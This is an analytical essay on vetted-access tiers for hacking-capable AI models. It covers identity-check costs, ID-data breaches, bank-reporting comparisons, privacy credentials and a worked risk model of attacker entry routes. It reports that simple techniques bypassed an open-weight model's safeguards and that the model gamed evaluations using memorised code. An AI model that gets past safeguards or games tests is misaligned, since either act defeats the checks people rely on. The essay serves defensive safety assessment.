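Honest applicants sometimes fail an identity check. One liveness system in the US government's tests rejected about 6% of real people. If 20,000 honest defenders applied through that system, about 1,200 would fail the first time. Most would presumably pass on the second attempt, but if one in ten of them kept failing, 120 qualified people would need an appeal. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed check. Anthropic reviews failures, but people it bans after verification must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form.

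People who pass an identity check lose their anonymity. Anthropic says that only it and Persona, its verification company, receive the identity data, unless the law requires disclosure. That exception could matter a lot to a researcher who studies spyware that her government uses, because a court order might connect her name to her questions.

Organisations also worry about exposing their data. CERT-In has restricted its use of Mythos to small datasets and controlled experiments because it doesn't want to expose sensitive government data on servers it can't control, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. An agency that limits its use in this way gets only part of the benefit of access.

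### What can happen to identity documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had compromised one of its customer-service suppliers and tried to extort a ransom. About 70,000 users may have had photographs of their government IDs exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses and messages to support staff.

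Discord's count of 70,000 users with exposed IDs is hard for outsiders to check. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the attackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photographs. Discord says they inflated their figures to put pressure on it. The supplier, 5CA, denied that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BeyondMachines (2025).

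The supplier had the photographs because it was reviewing appeals about users' ages. Discord offered appeals to protect honest users from mistakes, but this created a collection of documents worth stealing.

Persona had a much less serious incident in February 2026. Security researchers found nearly 2,500 files of readable source code on one of its test websites, according to Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*. Persona's security director, Harris (2026), confirmed the exposure in *Post-incident review*, but says the site held no customer data and the code was a readable version of what every user's browser already downloads. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the researchers' post. Neither account reports that a passport or selfie leaked.

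The researchers were more concerned about what the code could do. They counted 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watch lists and searching for news that linked someone to terrorism or espionage. Persona told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all of them (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). It's less clear which checks AI developers use. One of the researchers, vmfunc (2026), complained that Persona's chief executive first replied without mentioning "openai-watchlistdb", a name that came up in their findings.

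Because both Anthropic and OpenAI use Persona to verify identities, a breach there could affect security researchers who use either company's models. A foreign intelligence service would be interested in the names of people with access to models that can hack, even without copies of their passports.

### Effects on people who never apply

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that broad identity requirements for AI would harm a much larger group, the security researchers, academics and journalists who often ask models how attacks work. It expects many of them to stop asking if they know the government might review their questions. This is plausible, but Cato gives no measurements.

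The effect of an ID check would be hard to separate from the effect of keeping logs, because an ordinary paid account already links a user's questions to a payment card. A developer could learn more by introducing the check in some countries before others and comparing how often people ask about sensitive but legitimate topics.

Cato also expects broad rules to favour large AI companies, because start-ups would find it harder to afford compliance. Small customers face a similar problem. Setting up single sign-on and answering a developer's questions takes a firm of 20 people nearly as much work as a much larger firm, with far fewer people to do it.

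Some users would avoid the checks by moving to open-weight models. Honest researchers and criminals who do this may both lose the use of a better model, but the criminals benefit from escaping monitoring, because no developer can see what they ask a model on their own computers.

### Bank reporting as a comparison

Cato's main evidence comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious activity. Cato says that in one year the law cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the IRS, the US tax agency. These figures come from another Cato publication, *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026).

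The official count of 28.7 million reports comes from the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. It includes 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million of suspicious activity. The cash reports, about three-quarters of the total, were automatic and didn't mean that anyone suspected the customer. Another 1.8 million were about foreign accounts, which the account holders report themselves, so Anthony (2026) exaggerated slightly when he told Congress that the law had forced financial institutions to file all 28.7 million on their customers.

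The $59 billion cost estimate is much less certain. It comes from Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023). LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, commissioned the study. Forrester surveyed 160 managers in the United States and Canada, then multiplied the average cost they reported in each country by its number of financial institutions. The result may be much too high, because 62% of the managers worked for institutions with at least $10 billion in assets, while most American institutions are far smaller. Forrester doesn't describe any adjustment for this. The estimate also covers all work against financial crime, including enforcing sanctions.

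The survey gives mixed evidence on whether compliance hurts small institutions most. They were more likely than larger ones to report rising labour costs (78% against 63%), but less likely to report rising costs for software and outsourcing.

Anthony estimated the 275 investigations himself. The IRS hadn't published its total for 2025, so he assumed 2,631, the average of earlier years. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* reports that 11.7% of its criminal investigations began with a report under the Act, and that 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report. Anthony's figure matches this calculation:

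2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 ≈ 275

It therefore seems to leave out investigations that began with other reports, such as those on cash. Including them would give about 308. At least a third of these investigations weren't about tax.

More importantly, the figure of 275 covers only one agency and only the cases that a report started. In 88.6% of the unit's investigations, the main subject had appeared in at least one report. FinCEN also counts 5,957 FBI arrests and 2,795 convictions of people "tied to" reports. These figures don't show that the reports helped catch anyone, since many people who handle a lot of cash will have a report about them.

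Anthony argues that police mostly use the reports once they already suspect someone, when they could get the same records with a warrant. GAO's *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act* found that more than 72% of staff surveyed at six federal agencies had used the reports to find new suspects or expand existing investigations. That figure combines the two uses, so it doesn't show whether Anthony is right.

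Even with better figures, bank reporting would be a poor comparison for a vetted tier. Banks check nearly everybody and send the government millions of reports, while a developer with a vetted tier checks a few thousand people who want access. GAO found that verifying customers' identities made up 29% of compliance costs at 11 banks in 2018, and reporting another 28%. A developer that only vets applicants would avoid most of the reporting cost. Counting investigations also leaves out any criminals whom identity checks kept out, and nobody knows how many there are.

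The comparison with banking is fairer for a law that required developers to identify all their users and report the risky ones. Cato points out that a developer facing penalties for missing a dangerous customer would flag every borderline case, and that even routine patching might count as "cyber-related activity". Criminals could spread their work over several accounts, as bank customers split cash deposits to stay under the reporting limit. The developers' logs would also show which companies had unpatched weaknesses, which would make the logs a target for hackers.

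Cato accepts identity checks when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems, which describes Project Glasswing well. Cato's argument is therefore mostly about extending such checks to everyone else.

### When a vetted tier adds access

Restricting access looks much better when the alternative is refusing everyone. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, so outside defenders would not have had it at all without Glasswing. ENISA waited months for access, but it might have waited longer without vetting. Similarly, OpenAI's version for vetted users answers most of the advanced security requests that its general model refuses. It gave approved penetration testers a great deal of help without taking any access away from those OpenAI rejected.

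Restricting one ability can also let a developer release the rest of a model. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full capabilities. Without a way to give testers more access than other users, OpenAI would have had to withhold the whole model, remove the restricted ability for everyone or rely on its filters to stop attackers.

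People without access to a restricted model can benefit from what those with access find. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers, along with proposed fixes. No one outside the company has verified these figures.

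The argument that a tier adds access depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the model to everyone with reasonable safeguards, the tier takes access away. A tier can also make it easier to refuse the public, because the developer can tell honest defenders to apply. Anthropic's public Fable models already block most security work. A developer that claims its tier adds access should publish how often its public models refuse ordinary defensive tasks, before and after the tier opens.

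A restricted tier can hurt people outside it even if they keep the access they had. A freelancer who has the same model as last year will lose clients if a vetted consultancy using the restricted model can now do a week of her work in a day.

### Ways to lower the cost

#### Proving one fact without a name

A developer may need to know only one thing about an applicant, such as that she is over 18 or has a security certificate. A digital credential can prove this without revealing her name. A simple version works as follows:

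1. An issuer that knows her, such as a government or a professional body, lists several facts about her. It combines each fact with a different random number and turns the result into a hash.
2. The issuer signs the list of hashes and gives it to her with the facts and random numbers.
3. She sends the developer the signed list, one fact and that fact's random number.
4. The developer computes the hash for that fact, finds it on the list and checks the issuer's signature. It can't read the other facts, because it doesn't have their random numbers.

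Since the signed list stays the same, two developers could compare their copies and recognise her. More advanced credentials prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They can also give each developer a different permanent code for her, so a developer could ban her without learning who she is.

Investigators can't trace an attack to a user if nobody knows her name, though the issuer could keep a record that connects her to the code and disclose it only under a court order. She could also lend her credential to someone else, just as she could an account.

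Identity checks should accept documents as well as digital credentials. The World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people have no access to a digital ID for online transactions. In surveyed countries that offer such an ID, only about 32% of adults say they have one.

#### Vouching by institutions

A university could vouch for a researcher, or an open-source foundation for a volunteer, so that the developer doesn't need to see their passports. A national health service could do the same for small hospitals that the developer would never vet itself. Some institutions will vouch carelessly, like the staffing agencies that unknowingly helped North Korean workers. The developer could limit how many people each institution may nominate, and withdraw the right if its nominees misuse the model.

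Public bodies could also share a facility. Techzine reports that the European Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they plan to have ready by the end of 2026.

Vouching won't help an organisation that can't afford the model. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. A subsidy may matter more to a small hospital than an easier application.

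#### Deleting documents sooner

The number of applicants whose documents a thief could steal at any one time is roughly

applicants per day × days the provider keeps their documents

A provider that receives 100 applicants a day will hold documents from 36,500 people if it keeps each document for a year, but from only 700 if it deletes them after a week. A one-week limit is realistic, since Discord's short trial of Persona allowed storage for up to seven days.

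The provider can recognise banned people from a coded document number, without a picture of the whole passport. The developer should store its longer-lasting logs of users' requests separately from any identity data.

#### Appeals that can change the result

Applicants should be able to appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. If 3% of 20,000 applicants appealed and each case took half an hour, one reviewer would need 300 hours, or about two months. The reviewer could give a general reason for a rejection, such as an unreadable document, without explaining how the software detects forgeries. Discord's breach is a good reason to delete documents from appeals as quickly as those from the original application, or to inspect them on a video call without keeping a copy.

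To help a qualified freelancer whom the rules exclude, the reviewer would also need the power to make exceptions.

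## Adding up the assurance: a worked example

Whether vetting is worthwhile depends partly on how many attackers it keeps out. Developers have published few of the figures needed to work that out, so all the probabilities and numbers of people in this example are invented. The example can still show how the weaknesses of a restriction combine and which improvements matter most.

### Five ways in

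An attacker spends a year trying to get into a vetted tier of a model that is good at hacking. He has five routes:

| Route | Invented chance of success in a year |
|---|---|
| A false identity | 5% |
| His own identity with false credentials | 5% |
| A bought or stolen account | 10% |
| A recruited insider | 2% |
| A redeployer's product | 5% |

If he tries all five, and the result on one route has no bearing on the others, he stays out only when every route fails. His chance of getting in is therefore

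1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 24%

Together, the routes let in nearly a quarter of such attackers, though no single route lets in more than one in ten. A developer that reviewed each route separately might therefore be satisfied with all of them. An attacker who keeps trying for three years at the same yearly odds has about a 57% chance of getting in.

Making a single route harder to use has a limited effect on the total. If the developer halves the largest chance, from 10% to 5%, the total falls only to about 20%. Even if it could end the trade in accounts completely, the total would be 16%. It would have to halve all five chances to bring the total down to 13%.

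Taking one percentage point off any of the five routes lowers the total by about 0.8 points. The developer should start with the route where a point costs least to remove, which may not be the largest. If it has already spent heavily on checking passports, for example, it might lower the total more for the same money by making redeployers identify their users.

### How many people have access

The five routes leave out people who apply honestly, meet the criteria and then misuse the model. Let one admitted user in 10,000 be malicious. The chance that a tier with *n* users includes at least one is then

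1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The last column below adds the outside attacker and his 24% chance:

| Users | At least one malicious user | A malicious user or the outside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 72% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 90% |

With 100 users, nearly all of the risk comes from the outsider, so the developer should spend its money on blocking the ways an outsider could get access. With 10,000, it would probably have a malicious user among the people it approved, even if no outsider got past the checks. Better passport checks would do little to prevent this, and because screening catches so few of the rare misusers, the developer would have to rely on monitoring and on what the model still refuses to do.

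A rate of one in 10,000 would also be very hard to demonstrate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer would need about 30,000 user-years without any misuse, which would take a tier of 3,000 people ten years. The rate may also rise as the tier grows beyond the organisations the developer trusts most.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the five routes are independent. They are probably correlated, because an attacker with money and patience will do better on all of them. But whatever the correlation, the total must lie between 10% and 27%. It would be 10%, the largest single chance, if every attacker who could succeed by some other route could also buy an account. It would be 27%, the sum of the chances, if no attacker could succeed by more than one route.

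Mistakes in the inputs matter more. The total rises to about 60% if all five chances are really three times as high, and falls to about 9% if they are a third as high. A developer that reports "24%" without a range is therefore claiming far more precision than its estimate has.

Attackers also differ in skill, which an average doesn't show. Suppose half of them never get in, while the other half are twice as likely as the average to succeed on each route. The average for each route stays the same, and the overall share who get in hardly changes, at 22%. But the skilled half, who could also do the most damage with the model, get in 44% of the time. For a severe harm, an assessor should use the figure for skilled attackers.

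A skilled attacker may try only the weakest of the five routes and spend his whole budget on it. His chance there may be far above 10%, and stronger checks on the other four won't affect him. A casual attacker may try one false document and give up if it fails, so his chance is 5%.

Attackers may also share a method. If ten of them try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is about 94%, and on average two or three do. If all ten depend on the same broker, whose trick works either for everyone or for nobody, there is only a 24% chance that anyone gets in, but then all ten do. The average number is the same in both cases. A harm that takes only one successful attacker is therefore less likely when the method is shared. For fraud, a shared method means little damage in most years and severe damage in a few.

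### Measuring the inputs

Testing can replace many of the invented figures with measured ones, though every test misses something:

| What to measure | How to test it | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| False identities and credentials | Authorised testers apply under invented names or with invented careers | Methods that testers can't legally use, such as buying a stolen passport |
| Bought accounts | The developer buys accounts that sellers advertise | Private sales between people who know each other |
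| Recruited insiders | Testers offer money to users who agreed in advance to occasional tests, then count how many report it | Offers from a friend or a boss |
| Redeployers | Testers sign up as ordinary customers, and auditors trace a sample of requests | Products that the redeployer hasn't disclosed |
| Time to revocation | Admitted testers act out a misuse plan until somebody stops them | Attackers who are slower and more careful than the testers |

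Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If three of 60 false applications succeed, the best estimate of the success rate is 5%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Using 14% in the calculation raises the total from 24% to about 32%. Even if none succeed, the developer would need 59 attempts to say with 95% confidence that a false application has less than a 5% chance of success.

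Testers usually measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but the calculation uses the chance of success over a year. If attempts are independent, someone who tries once a month with a 2% chance each time has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in the year. The developer should therefore test whether it recognises rejected applicants who come back, since a good limit on repeat attempts may add more assurance than better document-checking software.

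When the developer buys accounts, it should record what they cost, how many really have vetted access and how long they keep working. Finding none for sale would be only weak evidence that vetted users aren't selling or renting out their access, because a security professional who rents out hers is unlikely to advertise it.

Time to revocation matters because an attacker who gets in hasn't yet done any harm. Roughly,

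chance of misuse = chance of entry × chance of finishing before revocation

If an attack takes 20 days of work with the model, and the developer stops half of its test misusers within 20 days, the 24% chance of entry becomes a 12% chance of completed misuse. That is about as good as halving the chance of entry by each of the five routes, and it probably costs less. Stopping misuse after entry also works against malicious members who passed the checks honestly. But it hardly helps against an attacker who needs only a few answers.

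A developer should repeat these tests regularly, and whenever it changes suppliers or opens the tier to a new group. It should also have an outside body run some of them, because staff who designed the checks may avoid the tricks they know would work.

### When a comparable model is free to download

An attacker who fails on all five routes can wait until somebody publishes an open-weight model that is just as good, then run it without any checks.

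How long he must wait depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, based on an index that combines many tests of general ability. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

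The general lag may not apply to hacking. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first estimate of the lag in cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. For each open model, it finds a closed model that did about as well and counts the months between their releases. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

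AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in capability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The vetted tiers restrict access to the capabilities gained in those jumps.

#### Newer estimates

In October, Barry found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3, the next version of the Chinese model, scored as high on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as the best closed models had six or seven months before. This doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

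Anthropic puts the wait for models comparable to Mythos Preview at about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argue that such models had arrived by late September. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker and has an interest in showing that it was right to restrict Mythos Preview. But their estimate isn't far from Epoch AI's.

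The most recent general estimate of the lag is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. He counted only closed models that the public could use. Developers may have reached the same score earlier with models they kept private or restricted, so the lag behind a vetted tier could be longer.

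Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that the private ones may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use open-weight models through outside companies that may serve a degraded version.

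Tests of hacking ability have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. When GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that testers had added to open-source code, its memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model may do worse on software it has never seen. But Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it's unclear how much this distorts the comparison. In a separate test of multistage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

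A direct comparison with a restricted model is more useful to an assessor than any of these averages. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a report by WIRED, describes such a comparison by the testing company Vals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with the access that Daybreak gives vetted users, met about 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. On the harder of the two, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek. Two scenarios are a small sample, but the results suggest that excluding someone from this tier no longer denies them much capability.

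Newer restricted models are further ahead. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's December results for three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with much stronger defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. An open-weight model about six months behind would presumably fail this test for now, so restricting access to the newest models' full abilities still keeps some capabilities from attackers.

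#### What the lag does to the calculation

If a comparable open-weight model appears after six months, the attacker's chance of getting into the tier during those six months matters more than his chance over the full year. Assuming the risk is constant through the year, that six-month chance is about 13%. If the model appears after four months, the chance up to then is about 9%. These lower figures aren't reassuring, because anyone can download the comparable model once it appears.

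By then, defenders may have used the time to fix their systems, so a developer should report what defenders fixed as well as whom it kept out. Systems they haven't fixed may still be at risk. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

None of the cyber estimates applies to biology. AISI tested only cyber ability and says its results can't be extended to other fields. A developer that restricts advice about pathogens would need its own comparison with open-weight models.

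### Wording the claim

#### A severe harm from a single event

One successful attacker may be enough to release a pathogen or take down a national power grid. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case in which the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people has to stay below one in ten million. A tier that lets in 24% of determined attackers lowers the risk about fourfold. If one such attacker tries each year, the model's remaining refusals, monitoring, the difficulty of the rest of the attack and any other barriers would together have to lower the risk by a further factor of about 2.4 million.

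An assessor should therefore not accept "only trusted people can use the model" as a main argument against such a harm. The claim should state a number of people and a period, use the figures for skilled attackers and specify what would end it. With the example's invented inputs, a developer could write:

> From 1 January to 30 June, at most 1,000 people can use this model with reduced refusals. If one skilled attacker tries to join them, there is about a one in three chance that somebody malicious has access during that time. The rest of this safety case therefore assumes that somebody does. This claim expires early if an open-weight model matches the restricted model on our attack tests.

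The one-in-three figure combines a skilled attacker's 25% chance of success over six months with the 10% chance that one of the 1,000 users is malicious. A real developer would give a range, and the assessor should judge the safety case at the worse end. If the argument fails as soon as one malicious person has access, better vetting won't fix it. The developer would have to make the model refuse more, even for vetted users, or keep the capability to itself.

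#### A small harm that happens often

For small, frequent harms, the number of cases matters more than whether there are any. Suppose 200 petty criminals a year try to buy an account in the tier and give up if they fail. At the invented 10% chance of success, 20 get in. If each breaks into two small businesses' websites a day and keeps the account for ten days on average, they will break into 400 websites. Cutting the average time to revocation to five days would prevent 200 of those break-ins, as many as halving the number of criminals who get in.

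The developer can check a claim like this within months, because there are enough cases to count:

> We expect people with access to this tier to use it for no more than 600 break-ins a year. Each month we count the cases we detect and add an estimate of those we miss, based on tests of our monitoring. If the total is above 50, we will stop admitting new users until we have found the cause.

An assessor should ask how the developer chose 600 and whether it would really stop admitting people. The estimate of missed cases deserves the most attention. If monitoring catches only one break-in in five, 20 detected cases in a month mean about 100 in total, twice the limit.

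The claim should also be limited to break-ins carried out with the restricted model. Petty criminals may prefer an open-weight model that costs $2–3 per attempt to an account they could lose at any moment. The developer's count could then fall every month while small businesses suffered as many break-ins as before.
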